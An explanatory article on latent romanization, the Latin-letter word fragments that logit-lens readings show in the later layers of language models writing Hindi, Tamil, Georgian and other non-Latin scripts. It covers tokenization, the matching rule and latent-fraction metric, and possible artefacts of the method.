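# Romanized Forms Inside Language Models That Write Non-Latin Scripts

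## Scripts, tokens and the logit lens

Latent romanization is the appearance of Latin-letter spellings inside a language model that is about to write a word in another script. Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *RomanLens*. In their opening example, they asked Llama-2 7B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, to translate the French word "porte" (door) into Hindi. The model produced दरवाजा, in Devanagari, the standard script for Hindi. A Hindi speaker typing in Latin letters would spell the same word "darwaza".

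Llama-2 7B has 32 layers, and only the last one feeds the output. Saji and colleagues applied the logit lens, a decoding tool, to the earlier layers. Between layers 20 and 29, some of the top-ranked tokens were fragments of the Latin spelling of the word being generated, including "w", "aza", "j" and a few single vowels. Devanagari tokens predominated closer to the output. The Latin fragments appeared intermittently across layers and became more prominent as the model generated more of the word, though in the study's larger tests they appeared in only a minority of generation steps.

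Nothing in the prompt called for Hindi in Latin letters. The model may use something like a romanized spelling as an intermediate step, or the logit lens may be showing some other content in Latin letters because those are the nearest tokens available. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of scripts, how models split text into tokens, and what the logit lens calculates.

### Languages, scripts and romanized spelling

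The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Script Property* (2025), part of the standard that gives every character on a computer its number, describes a script as "a collection of letters and other written signs". Many languages can share one script. Russian, Ukrainian and Serbian each use a different subset of Cyrillic, and hundreds of languages at least use the Latin script. A language can also change its script, as Turkish did from Arabic to Latin, or combine several, as Japanese does in ordinary text. Hindi and Urdu speakers largely understand one another, but standard Hindi is written in Devanagari and standard Urdu in a Perso-Arabic script.

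Transliteration rewrites a word in another script while keeping the language and, roughly, the sound. Romanization is transliteration into Latin letters. For example, *aap kaise hain* ("how are you?"), from *The Invisible Gap* (2026), uses Latin letters but contains no English.

Some languages are routinely written in two scripts. Serbian has a standard spelling in both Cyrillic and Latin, and the two correspond almost letter for letter. In South Asia, the Latin form is informal. *Low-Resource Transliteration for Roman-Urdu and Urdu Using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) traces its use to early computers and phones, whose keyboards and software did not support native scripts. People kept using it after those devices were replaced. In a corpus of patients' WhatsApp conversations cited in *The Invisible Gap*, 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were romanized. This is a single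 medical corpus, so the shares may differ in other kinds of messaging.

Chinese has an official romanization, pinyin, but most Indian languages have no equivalent in common use, so people write down roughly what they hear. Roark, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2020), in *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script*, cite a blog's comment thread in which the Hindi word for corruption appears as "bhrastachar", "bhrashtachar", "barashtachaar" and "bharastachar". For their own dataset, Dakshina, they asked native speakers of 12 languages how they would write a given word in Latin letters and whether they could think of other ways. The averages ranged from 1.7 spellings per word in Sinhala to 4.2 in Gujarati and Urdu, with Hindi at 1.8. Spelling also varies with accent and neighbouring sounds. The same written syllable usually becomes "sam" in *sampurn* (complete) and "san" in *sanskrit*,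 because the lips close for the "p". The variants multiply over a sentence. *Bollyrics* (2020), which describes a generator of Hindi song lyrics, counts 64 ways to romanize the three words "ye jaruri hai" ("it is necessary").

Romanized spellings vary, so a search inside a model for the pieces of "darwaza" can miss pieces of "darvaza". Romanization also removes the easiest clue to a word's language, which is its native script. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) lists four spellings of the word for "complete" that annotators gave for both Hindi and Urdu. It also reports that the best earlier software identified Indian languages with nearly 99% accuracy in native script but only a little over 80% in romanized form. That test used full sentences, which carry far more evidence than a two-letter fragment in a middle layer.

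Romanization can also lose meaning. *Scripts Through Time* (Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre, 2026), a survey of transliteration in language technology, singles out Chinese, where different characters with the same sound share one Latin spelling.

### Tokens and bytes

Language models read and write text as tokens rather than directly as letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the input into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has 32,000 entries in Llama-2. Many tokenizers get their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. This method starts with very small units, merges the two that most often appear side by side in a training corpus into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. When the corpus is mostly English, whole English words become tokens, but Hindi words stay in pieces because their letter pairs are rarely common enough to be merged.

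Token fertility, the average number of tokens per word, measures the difference. Pramod (2026), in *Efficiency Measured in English*, tested the Llama-2 tokenizer used by a smaller model, TinyLlama. It needed 1.34 tokens per word in Latin script, 6.67 in Devanagari and 22.60 in Kannada. Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*, warns that fertility is most reliable within a single language, since a "word" is not the same unit in every language, and Chinese and Thai do not put spaces between words. But Pramod also ran the same Kannada text through MuRIL, a model whose vocabulary covers Indian languages, and it needed only 1.75 tokens per word, so most of the gap must come from the vocabulary.

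Some tokens are smaller than a character. UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, takes one byte for an unaccented Latin letter and three for a Devanagari character. Llama-2's tokenizer keeps characters whole if they are in its vocabulary and breaks the others into bytes, a design called byte fallback. In Pramod's test, single bytes made up 89.4% of the tokens for Kannada but only 9.6% for Devanagari. Llama-2 therefore spells Hindi mostly character by character, and a tool that prints its tokens can show legible Devanagari. For this reason, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) chose the larger Llama-2 13B for an illustration in *The Latin Substrate*.

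Byte-level tokenizers, such as those of GPT-2 and Llama-3, start with single bytes and merge them into longer tokens. Shravan (2026), in *BrahmicTokenizer-131K*, uses the letter न ("na") as an example. The tokenizer represents its three bytes, E0, A4 and A8, as the printable characters "à", "¤" and "¨". Unless the training corpus contained enough Devanagari for these bytes to merge, they remain three separate tokens that a Hindi reader would not recognise. The first byte does not identify the script, because characters in Bengali, Tamil and Thai also begin with E0.

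How often tokenizers fall back to bytes depends on the model and the script. Shravan lists Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 among the tokenizers that do so on most Indian scripts. For Devanagari, however, some of Llama-3's tokens must hold complete characters, because *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) measured an average of 4.84 bytes per token on Nepali, which uses that script. Fallback is worse for some other scripts, even in current models. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) finds that the tokenizers of MiniMax and MiniCPM5 reduce every Lao and Burmese character to bytes.

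Regmi and colleagues also found a cause of splitting unrelated to scarce data. Before any merging, many byte-level tokenizers divide text into words with a rule inherited from GPT-2, which defines a word as an unbroken run of letters. In Devanagari, a vowel after a consonant is usually written as a mark attached to that consonant, and Unicode does not class these marks as letters. The rule therefore cuts the word at each mark, and merges cannot cross a cut, so the Nepali word for "Nepali" is split into six pieces. To isolate this effect, they trained two tokenizers that differed only in this rule. The tokenizer with the GPT-2 rule needed 4.78 tokens per Nepali word, while the other needed 1.58. Raising the share of Nepali in the training text from 5% to 95% changed the number of tokens per word by only 1.7% for the tokenizer with the GPT-2 rule.

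Romanized text avoids much of this. Using the Dakshina sentences, which come in both native script and romanized form, *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) found that the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 needed only 0.25 to 0.53 times as many tokens for the romanized version. But the Latin alphabet doesn't inherently need fewer tokens. With the tokenizer of Sarvam-30B, an Indian model whose vocabulary was built for Indian scripts, romanized text took 9% to 37% more tokens than native script for ten of eleven Indian languages. *What If Chinese Were Latinized?* (2026) trained separate tokenizers on Chinese characters and on pinyin, and found that pinyin needed about 10% more tokens than characters.

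### What the logit lens calculates

At each token position the model holds a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-2 7B. Every layer reads this vector, together with those at earlier positions, and adds its own result to it:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + fₗ

Here hₗ is the vector after layer l, and fₗ is the layer's contribution. The running total is called the residual stream. A layer can only add to this total, but it can cancel part of what came before by adding its negative.

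After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector to a standard scale and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by the vector gives that token's score, or logit, which is high when the two point in similar directions. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

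The vector has the same length at every layer, so nothing prevents a researcher from taking these final steps early. That is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020:

pₗ = softmax(U · norm(hₗ))

The result pₗ is a full set of next-token probabilities for layer l. At the last layer it is the model's prediction, and at an earlier layer, such as layer 22, it is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. When Saji and colleagues report "aza" in a middle layer, they mean that the token "aza" has a high probability in pₗ for that layer.

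Those remaining layers do add something, and training never required vectors from the middle of the network to be decodable with U. Gurgurov and colleagues caution that the lens can be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers, and they treat its readings as a sign of what is decodable, not as direct evidence of cause. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the lens spreads them over the vocabulary even when the vector resembles no token in particular. It also cannot represent content for which the vocabulary has no token. A high probability for "aza" shows that the normalized vector scores well against one row of U, but researchers have to intervene in the model to find out whether any later layer uses that fact.

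In activation patching, researchers copy an internal activation from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. A steering vector is a direction they add to a model's activations to push its output towards some property, such as a particular script. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network trained to express each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

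### English words and Latin letters

English anchoring is the claim that a model's intermediate representations lie closer to English than to the language it is reading or writing. Its best-known support comes from Wendler and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that the logit lens showed English words in the middle layers of Llama-2 models while the models worked in other languages.

Romanized fragments complicate that claim because they use the same alphabet as English but aren't English words. "Darwaza" is still a Hindi word when written in Latin letters. A model trained mainly on English might favor English vocabulary, or it might only favor Latin letters. A researcher who counts every Latin-letter token as English will mistake the second case for the first.

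One reading can show both the English tokens that English anchoring predicts and romanized tokens that it doesn't. When Llama-2 13B translates the French word for "door" into Arabic, the lens shows "door" and "gate" from layer 20 into the mid-thirties. Then, at one position, it shows "Bab", the Arabic word in Latin letters, followed by Arabic letters near the top layers.

Other tokens are hard to classify as English or romanized text. The Hindi for "rope" is *rassi*, so the token "r" could be the start of either word, and Saji and colleagues discard samples with that kind of overlap. Some romanized Hindi words are also English words, such as "main", the usual Latin spelling of the Hindi for "I". Loanwords are even harder to classify. For டெம்பிள், a Tamil word borrowed from English, Roark and colleagues recorded four Latin spellings from annotators. Three were "temple" and one was "tempil".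 If a lens finds "temple", the letters alone don't show whether it is romanized Tamil or English.

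## Romanized word pieces seen with the logit lens

To count romanized pieces, Saji and colleagues devised a rule for telling them from English ones and applied it to seven languages. Their counts remain the main evidence for latent romanization.

### Models, languages and tasks

They studied Llama-2 7B and 13B, Mistral-7B, and both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2 9B. All of these models have open weights and were trained mostly on English text.

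Five of the languages are Indian, and each has its own script. Hindi and Gujarati belong to one language family, and Tamil, Telugu and Malayalam to another. The other two are Georgian, which has its own alphabet, and Chinese. The test words came from a list of simple words that Wendler and colleagues had used in their work on English anchoring. The researchers translated the list with Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, and checked the translations by hand. Each count is an average over more than 100 words.

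The models had to produce each word in three ways:

- **Translation.** The prompt gives five word pairs, such as the French and Hindi words for "fish", and then a sixth French word on its own.
- **Repetition.** The layout is the same, but both words in a pair are the same Hindi word, so the model only has to copy.
- **Cloze.** The prompt gives two sentences with a missing word and their answers, then a third sentence without one. In the Hindi example, the missing word is something people give as a gift and find in gardens.

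The Hindi prompts for repetition and cloze contain no Latin letters, so if the lens shows Latin pieces during those tasks, the model can't have copied them from the prompt. The translation prompts do contain Latin letters, because the source word is French or English.

The researchers searched for romanized pieces using only one Latin spelling per answer word. For the Indian languages, they used IndicXlit, a model trained on pairs of native and romanized words, which produces spellings that native speakers commonly use. They also tried ITRANS, another romanization scheme, and found its output worse. For Chinese they used pypinyin, a program that converts characters to pinyin, and for Georgian they used Unidecode, which replaces characters with plain Latin ones.

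They did not run every model on every language:

| Model | Languages counted | Source language for translation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, instruction-tuned | All seven in translation and cloze, the five Indian languages in repetition | English |
| Gemma-2 9B, Llama-2 7B and Llama-2 13B | The five Indian languages | French |
| Mistral-7B | Hindi, Tamil, Telugu, Georgian and Chinese | English |

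The evidence on Georgian and Chinese therefore comes from two models, and none of it from Llama-2.

### The matching rule

For each token the model generated in its answer, the researchers applied the logit lens to each of the last ten layers and checked whether any token on a list of romanized pieces had a probability above 0.1. For the first token, the list contained beginnings of the romanized word, with or without a leading space. For the last token it contained endings, and for the tokens in between it contained any unbroken stretch of the word. The list always included the full romanized word. Only pieces that exist as tokens in the model's vocabulary could match.

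The Hindi word for "flower" is फूल, romanized as "phool". Suppose that a tokenizer splits it into its three written signs, so that the model needs three steps to write it:

| Step | Sign the model writes | Latin pieces that count |
|---|---|---|
| First | फ ("ph") | p, ph, pho, phoo, phool, each with or without a leading space |
| Middle | ू ("oo") | Any stretch of the word, such as h, oo, pho or ool |
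| Last | ल ("l") | phool, hool, ool, ol, l |

The middle steps need a loose rule because the Latin pieces do not line up with the native signs. In Saji and colleagues' reading of Llama-2 7B writing "darwaza", once the model has written the Devanagari for "darw", the next sign is the vowel "a", but the top token from layer 25 to layer 28 is "aza", the whole remainder of the word. One step later, after the model has written that "a", "aza" is still the top token in several layers.

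Saji and colleagues compared each list of romanized pieces with a similar list for the English translation to find overlaps, such as the "r" that *rassi* shares with "rope". Their rule excludes words with such overlaps from the statistics. "Phool" passes because it shares no relevant piece with "flower". The rule would exclude "darwaza", the best-known illustration of latent romanization, because it and "door" both begin with "d".

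The check compares the romanized word only with its own translation, so it can count an unrelated English word as romanized. In another reading, for the Malayalam word *pushpam* (flower), the lens shows "push", which would count because it has nothing in common with "flower". Some matches may therefore be accidental.

The threshold of 0.1 is fairly strict. Probabilities sum to one, so no more than nine tokens can exceed it at once, and a romanized piece must be among the most probable tokens to count. Saji and colleagues compared 0.1 with 0.05 and 0.01 and judged that it best balanced missed pieces against false matches. The rule also applies to each piece separately. If "ph" and "pho" each had a probability of 0.06, neither would count, even though their combined probability would be 0.12.

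### The latent fraction

The latent fraction turns these checks into one number per layer. For layer l, step t and word i, let R be the list of romanized pieces that count at that step. Then

m(l, t, i) = 1 if the most probable piece in R has a probability above 0.1, and 0 otherwise

LF(l) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ m(l, t, i)

N is the number of words and Tᵢ is the number of steps that word i takes. The inner sum gives the share of a word's steps that have a match, and the outer sum averages that share over all words, so long and short words count equally.

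In an invented example using "phool" again, the best matching piece at layer 28 is "ph" at the first step, with probability 0.04, "oo" at the second, with 0.30, and "l" at the third, with 0.15. The values of m are 0, 1 and 1, so two thirds of the word's steps have a match. If the only other word in the sample had no match at layer 28, the latent fraction for that layer would be one third.

Saji and colleagues also calculated the fraction for the first and last steps separately. For the last step, they put all but the final token of the correct answer into the prompt and examined what the model did next. The model therefore had the right beginning of the word, even if it would have written something else on its own.

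### How often the pieces appear

In the main result, romanized pieces passed the threshold in six of the seven languages when the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B translated from English. Chinese was the exception, and it is still unclear why.

In most languages, the latent fraction at a word's first token was at most about 0.01 in any of the ten layers, meaning that romanized pieces passed the threshold for at most about one word in a hundred. At the last token, the fraction reached up to about 0.2, or one word in five.

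These rates are low. The paper's abstract says that intermediate layers "frequently" represent words in romanized form, but its list of contributions says "occasionally", which fits the numbers better. However, each latent fraction describes only one layer, so the share of words with a match somewhere in the ten layers can be higher. For example, if a piece appears at layer 36 for one word and at layer 38 for another, neither layer's figure includes both words.

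Saji and colleagues used that more generous measure to compare the three tasks. They looked at the last step of each word and counted it if a romanized piece passed the threshold in any of the ten layers. Such pieces appeared in all three tasks, most often in repetition.

Their explanation is that copying a word is easier than translating it or working it out from a sentence, so the model may reach the answer in an earlier layer and keep it in romanized form until the last few layers, where earlier research had found many of the neurons specialised for particular languages. The lens counts cannot test this idea. But the repetition result does show, at least for Hindi, that the romanized pieces are not left over from a French or English source word, because those prompts contain no Latin letters.

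The researchers explain the rise from the first step to the last similarly, saying that the model has to choose a word at the first step but has little left to decide by the last. The rise doesn't come from a longer list of acceptable pieces, since "phool" has ten at the first step and only five at the last. English tokens may also contribute, because at the start of a word they often hold much of the probability in these layers, leaving less for anything else. However, the list for the last step always includes a single letter, and a common one such as "a" could match by chance.

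### Which layers the counts cover

Saji and colleagues counted romanized pieces only in the last ten layers, because that was where they had seen legible ones when they inspected individual readings. Those layers are roughly the final quarter of Gemma-2 9B (42 layers) and Llama-2 13B (40 layers), and a little less than the final third of Llama-2 7B and Mistral-7B (32 layers each). Descriptions of latent romanization often place it in a model's middle layers, which these counts do not cover.

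Even within that range, the pieces were concentrated towards the end. The latent fraction tended to rise just before the last layers, and the paper's discussion places the pieces in the last six or seven, so "late layers" would be a more accurate description than "middle layers". The counts don't show whether romanized pieces also appear earlier.

The individual readings do cover more layers, and more scripts. Besides the seven languages they counted, Saji and colleagues inspected one word each in five others:

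| Language | Word (romanized) | Meaning | Latin pieces in the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | agape | love | ga, ape, pe, e |
| Ukrainian | dobro | good | bro |
| Hebrew | zman | time | man, an |
| Arabic | bab | door | bab, ab |
| Amharic | muzika | music | muzy, z |

The Amharic reading is from the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B and the others are from Llama-2 13B. These readings suggest that the effect is not limited to Indian scripts or Georgian, but one word per language is too few to measure how often it occurs. Some of the pieces are ambiguous because "ape", "bro" and "man" are also English words. "Muzy" resembles the start of "muzika" but would not count under the matching rule because "muzika" does not contain it.

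### English, romanized and native forms

Saji and colleagues also used the lens to track the total probability of each language across the layers. They considered only the first token of the answer and added up the probabilities of all the pieces that could begin it, instead of looking for a single piece above 0.1. If the English answer is "fast" and a synonym is "swift", the English total includes "f", "fa", "fas", "fast", "s", "sw" and so on, with and without a leading space. They calculated the total for the target language in the same way.

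When the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B translated from French into Malayalam or Tamil, the total probability for English rose in the middle layers and stayed high until the last few. The target language became dominant only then, with native tokens starting to appear at about layer 40 of 42. Wendler and colleagues had reported the same order for Llama-2.

The researchers then repeated the test of translation from French into Malayalam or Tamil, but had the model write its answer in Latin letters. English tokens again appeared first, but the target-language tokens appeared one or two layers earlier than they had in native script. The base version of Gemma-2 9B did the same for all five Indian languages, and so did Llama-2 13B for Hindi, Malayalam and Tamil. In the native-script runs, the target-language total started to rise later but climbed more steeply.

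Saji and colleagues conclude that romanization helps the model progress faster towards language-specific output. The result fits their view that a romanized form comes before the native one, but the evidence is indirect because the prompt here called for Latin letters. Part of the gap may also come from the measure, which sums over the beginnings of a word. The vocabulary of a model trained mainly on English probably contains more beginnings of a word's Latin spelling than of its native spelling, which gives the Latin version an advantage.

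Together, these results don't establish that each token passes through three stages, from English to a romanized form to the native script. The English stage is clearest at the first token of a word, where romanized pieces are almost absent.

The reading for "darwaza" shows how the pattern can change within one word. The following table gives the top tokens at three successive steps in Llama-2 7B, from layer 20 upwards:

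| Already written | Layers 20 and up | Just before the native sign | Native sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| द ("d") | door | door (layer 29) | र, from layer 30 |
| दर ("dar") | door | w (layer 29) | व, from layer 30 |
| दरव ("darw") | unrelated fragments such as "inkel" | aza (layers 25 to 28) | ा, from layer 29 |

Only the middle row contains all three stages, and its romanized stage lasts for a single layer. In the first row, the lens output goes straight from English to Devanagari. The third row has no English, at least from layer 20 on. The Arabic reading for "door" also mixes the first two patterns. The forms therefore tend to appear in the order English, romanized, native, but many tokens skip at least one of them.

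### Transliteration between non-Latin scripts

A year after the first study, Gurgurov and colleagues applied the same measure to transliteration. After seeing five examples, a model had to rewrite a word from one non-Latin script in another. The task did not require a Latin-script version of the word.

They used Malayalam words with Devanagari, Telugu, Arabic, Cyrillic and Greek as target scripts. A second set used Greek words with Devanagari, Telugu, Gujarati, Arabic and Cyrillic as targets. The results are averages over about 130 words from Saji and colleagues' dataset. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the correct spelling in each target script.

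In one example, Llama-2 13B rewrites the Malayalam word for "tiger" (*kaduva* in Latin letters) in Devanagari, and the logit lens shows the pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" between layer 20 and the output. In another, the model rewrites the Hindi word for "rain" (*barish*) in Cyrillic, and the lens shows "bar" and "ari" in intermediate layers.

The counts cover Llama-2 13B, Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, and the 8B and 32B versions of Aya-Expanse, Cohere's multilingual model family. Gurgurov and colleagues again looked only at the last ten layers. When Llama-3.1 8B transliterated from Malayalam, they found romanized pieces in the upper layers for all five target scripts. They found the same pattern in the other models and with Greek as the source. The latent fraction was consistently higher than in the first study's translation, repetition and cloze tasks.

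This extends the finding to a much larger model and to a family that Cohere designed to be multilingual, so latent romanization is not limited to small models trained mainly on English. The higher rates are harder to interpret because only one of the five models, Llama-2 13B, was in the earlier study. For the other four, the model changed as well as the task.

If the task is the cause, this may be because transliteration depends on how a word is spelled and pronounced, and hardly at all on its meaning. Gurgurov and colleagues compare the romanized pieces to the way people use pronunciation to move between scripts. The first study's results seem consistent with this, since its rate was highest in repetition. In both transliteration and repetition, the prompt already contains the word in a non-Latin script, so the model doesn't need to go through English to find it.

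The paper gives two slightly different definitions of its measure. In the main text, a romanized piece counts if it is the lens's top prediction and has a probability above 0.1. The formula in the appendix requires only a probability above 0.1 and is identical to Saji and colleagues'. The main text's definition is stricter, so it can only lower the count. If the researchers used it, the real difference between transliteration and the earlier tasks is at least as large as the one they report.

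### Evidence from other research groups

The transliteration study is best read as an extension of the first study by overlapping authors. Saji is one of its three equally contributing lead authors, and the study reuses the first study's word list and latent fraction. If the matching rule accepts too many word pieces that match by accident, the results of both studies are inflated. No independent group appears to have repeated the count.

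The 2026 survey by Jayakumar and colleagues cites only the first study for latent romanization and calls the observation "nascent". Jayakumar and Dabre, two of the survey's three authors, also co-wrote that study.

Other researchers have used the lens on multilingual models without looking for romanized spellings. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) examines Aya-23, an earlier multilingual model, using the same threshold of 0.1 and adding up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages at each layer. This can show at which layer each language emerges, but it doesn't separate a word's romanized spelling from its native one.

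The closest independent check is of the order in which languages appear across a model's layers. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) studied translation in three newer models, Gemma-3 4B, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama-3.1 8B. In Gemma-3 4B, which has 34 layers, the logit lens showed Latin-script and English tokens rising at about layer 16, and Cyrillic and Chinese characters only at about layer 24.

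They also tested the order by activation patching. They took the internal vector at the end of a prompt for a translation the model does well and copied it, one layer at a time, into a run where the model translates the same sentence badly. When the good translation was into English, the patch began to switch the output to English at about layer 16 in Gemma-3 4B, layer 18 in Qwen3.5 9B and layer 13 in Llama-3.1 8B. The switch to a specific language other than English began later, at layers 24, 28 and 24 respectively.

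The early switch is well supported, since between 68% and 94% of outputs in Gemma-3 4B ended up in English. Fewer cases support the late switch. Patching from a translation into Chinese changed 44% of the outputs that would otherwise have been in Khmer, and patching between Ukrainian and Russian changed only 8%.

Qian and Scherrer confirm, with different models and a partly different method, that English tends to come before the specific target language. Their work has less bearing on the romanized stage because they did not count English words separately from pieces of romanized Russian or Chinese. A rise in Latin-script tokens at layer 16 could include both.

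## How tokenizers and lenses shape what is seen

A Latin-script token in a lens reading can match a romanized word by accident, or stand out only because the native-script tokens around it are illegible. Even a match that is not accidental can appear in a model that never forms a Latin spelling.

### Accidental matches

"Darwaza" contains 26 distinct strings of consecutive letters. Five are single letters and six are pairs, such as "ar" and "wa". Under the matching rule that Saji and colleagues used, any of the 26 that exists as a token counts as a match at a middle step. Many of the short ones also occur in unrelated words. *Barish* (rain) also contains "ar", so a lens reading of "ar" fits both words.

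A baseline would show how much this matters. A researcher could check each reading twice, first against the pieces of the word the model is writing and then against the pieces of an unrelated word of similar length from the same language. The difference is the share of matches specific to the right word:

excess(l) = LF(l) − LFᵤ(l)

LF(l) is the usual latent fraction at layer l, and LFᵤ(l) is the same fraction computed with pieces from unrelated words. Suppose that 20% of last steps match the right word. If 15% also match an unrelated word, only 5 percentage points are specific to the right one. If only 1% match an unrelated word, 19 points are.

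Saji and colleagues report no such baseline and no false-positive rate for their threshold of 0.1. Gurgurov and colleagues adopted their formula, which doesn't correct for chance. The missing correction matters most at the last step of a word, where the latent fraction was highest and a shared final letter is enough for a match.

However, chance is unlikely to explain all the matches, especially those with longer pieces. Few unrelated words contain "aza", and the pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" follow the Malayalam word *kaduva* (tiger) from beginning to end. But researchers pick such examples as illustrations, so the examples can't show what share of the full count is real. Counting only pieces of three or more letters would be a simple partial check.

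Another useful baseline is how much Latin text the lens shows when it has little to decode. Qian and Scherrer added up the probability of all tokens in a script instead of searching for particular spellings, so accidental spelling matches can't inflate their totals. When the model translated from English into Nynorsk, a written standard of Norwegian, Latin tokens held about half of the probability through layer 15 and 94% by layer 19. When it translated into Russian, Cyrillic tokens held only 5% to 10% through layer 23. The lens therefore often shows Latin letters even in layers with no sign of the answer.

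A legible Latin fragment may also be unrelated to the text. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen et al., 2026) applied the logit lens to Ministral-3-8B, a model from Mistral. The top token was "Krie" in every layer from 8 to 21, both at "Monday" in a list of weekdays and at "The", the first word of a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. The threshold of 0.1 will exclude some readings like this, but only those with a low probability.

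### Native characters split into bytes

Tokenizers can make the native script hard to see in a lens's output. Suppose a model has to write क ("ka") one byte at a time. At the first step, the vector may already determine the whole character, but the only native token that fits is its first byte, E0, which several other scripts share. The Latin "ka" can be a single token, so someone reading the output will notice "ka" and may overlook the byte, even if the byte has the higher probability.

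Some byte tokens look Latin when printed. *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks* (2025) gives an Arabic example in which the Llama-3.2 tokenizer's token for the letter س prints as "Ø³". Unicode classes "Ø" as a Latin letter, so a program that sorts printed tokens by script would count this Arabic letter as Latin unless it first turned the token back into bytes. A search for romanized spellings is less prone to this error because plain romanizations don't contain "Ø".

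The size of the problem depends on the script. In a test of three tokenizers on text in 33 languages, *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* found that fallback bytes made up between 0.003% and 45% of tokens. Pramod found that 93.6% of the tokens TinyLlama's tokenizer produced for Odia, an Indian language with its own script, had no lexical content. The usual check for tokenizer failure, which counts characters marked as unknown, found none because a tokenizer with byte fallback can encode any character. Researchers have to inspect the tokens to notice the problem.

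Tokenizer differences complicate comparisons between models. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) lists Llama-2 and Mistral among the models with byte-fallback tokenizers, whereas Llama-3's is byte-level. Gurgurov and colleagues' comparison of Llama-2 13B with Llama-3.1 8B therefore changes the tokenizer along with the model.

The latent fraction is sensitive to how the tokenizer splits text because it is a share of generation steps. फूल ("phool") takes three steps if each written sign is one token, but nine if the tokenizer splits each sign into three bytes. Seven of the nine are middle steps, where any stretch of the romanized word counts. The last step only completes a character that the model has already begun. The latent fraction could rise or fall, but it would no longer measure the same thing.

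Saji and colleagues acknowledge that characters split into bytes complicate their analysis. But this splitting can't explain their opening example, "darwaza", because Llama-2 has whole tokens for the Devanagari signs that the lens readings cover, and the Latin pieces still come first.

### How Latin letters can appear without a Latin spelling

A model might represent how a word sounds before it selects a script. If Latin tokens match that intermediate state slightly better than native-script tokens do, the lens will show Latin letters even though the model has no separate romanization step.

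An invented example with two numbers makes this concrete. The first number measures how strongly the state represents the sound "ka", and the second measures how strongly it favors Devanagari. The vocabulary has two tokens, each with its own row in the unembedding matrix:

- **"ka"** has the row (1, −0.2).
- **"क"** has the row (0.9, 1).

Each score is the product of the first numbers plus the product of the second numbers:

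| State | Score for "ka" | Score for "क" | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 × 1 + 0 × (−0.2) = 3.0 | 3 × 0.9 + 0 × 1 = 2.7 | ka |
| (3, 2) | 3 × 1 + 2 × (−0.2) = 2.6 | 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 1 = 4.7 | क |

In the first state, the model has a sound but no preference for a script. The lens shows "ka" with a probability of 57%, well above the threshold of 0.1. A later layer then adds 2 to the script number, and the lens shows "क" with a probability of 89%. The sound stays the same throughout and the model only adds a script, but through the lens it looks as if the model wrote the syllable in Latin letters and then transliterated it.

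A model with a real romanized step could produce the same readings. Its state might be (3, −1), which actively favors Latin script and gives scores of 3.2 for "ka" and 1.7 for "क". A later layer would have to reverse that preference before the model could write Devanagari. The lens's top token is "ka" for both (3, 0) and (3, −1), so it can't distinguish a state that favors Latin script from one that doesn't yet favor either script. In an actual language model, the probabilities don't settle this either, because nobody knows in advance what values a state that favors neither script should give.

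The example assumes that script has its own direction, which Gurgurov and colleagues found by steering. It also assumes that tokens for the same syllable in different scripts have similar rows. In related work, He and colleagues found overlap between the rows of English and Chinese words with the same meaning, but they did not test different spellings of the same sound.

Their logit-lens readings also include a case where the language of the top token would be misleading. Qwen3.5-2B, a small model from Alibaba, processed the opening of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, "It was the best of times, it". At the second "it", the top token in layer 18 was 最差, Chinese for "worst". The text continues "was the worst of times", so the model may have been anticipating that word. The Chinese token doesn't show that the model translated the sentence from Chinese.

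### Tuned lenses

One response to these problems is to correct the intermediate vector before decoding it. A fitted lens does this with a map that researchers estimate from a collection of text. In the tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, each layer has a matrix M and a constant vector b:

pₗ = softmax(U · norm(Mₗhₗ + bₗ))

Training adjusts M and b until the lens's probabilities at layer l are as close as possible to the model's final ones.

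Saji and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because its readings could miss a romanized stage that exists in the model. If the final output is in Devanagari, the lens is trained to show Devanagari at every layer.

Later evidence supports their concern. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared several lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt required the model to think of Mars first in order to answer "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" before "red" in the upper layers. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model, with "Mars" only at lower ranks. Across six sets of prompts with a known intermediate idea, the tuned lens recovered that idea less often than the logit lens.

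Panchal, Varshney and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach to Saji and colleagues. In *Indic-TunedLens*, they fitted a tuned lens for Sarvam-1, an Indian model, using text in English and ten Indian languages, with one map per layer shared by all the languages. They tested the lens on exam questions in English and nine of the Indian languages, measuring how often its top token matched the model's final prediction.

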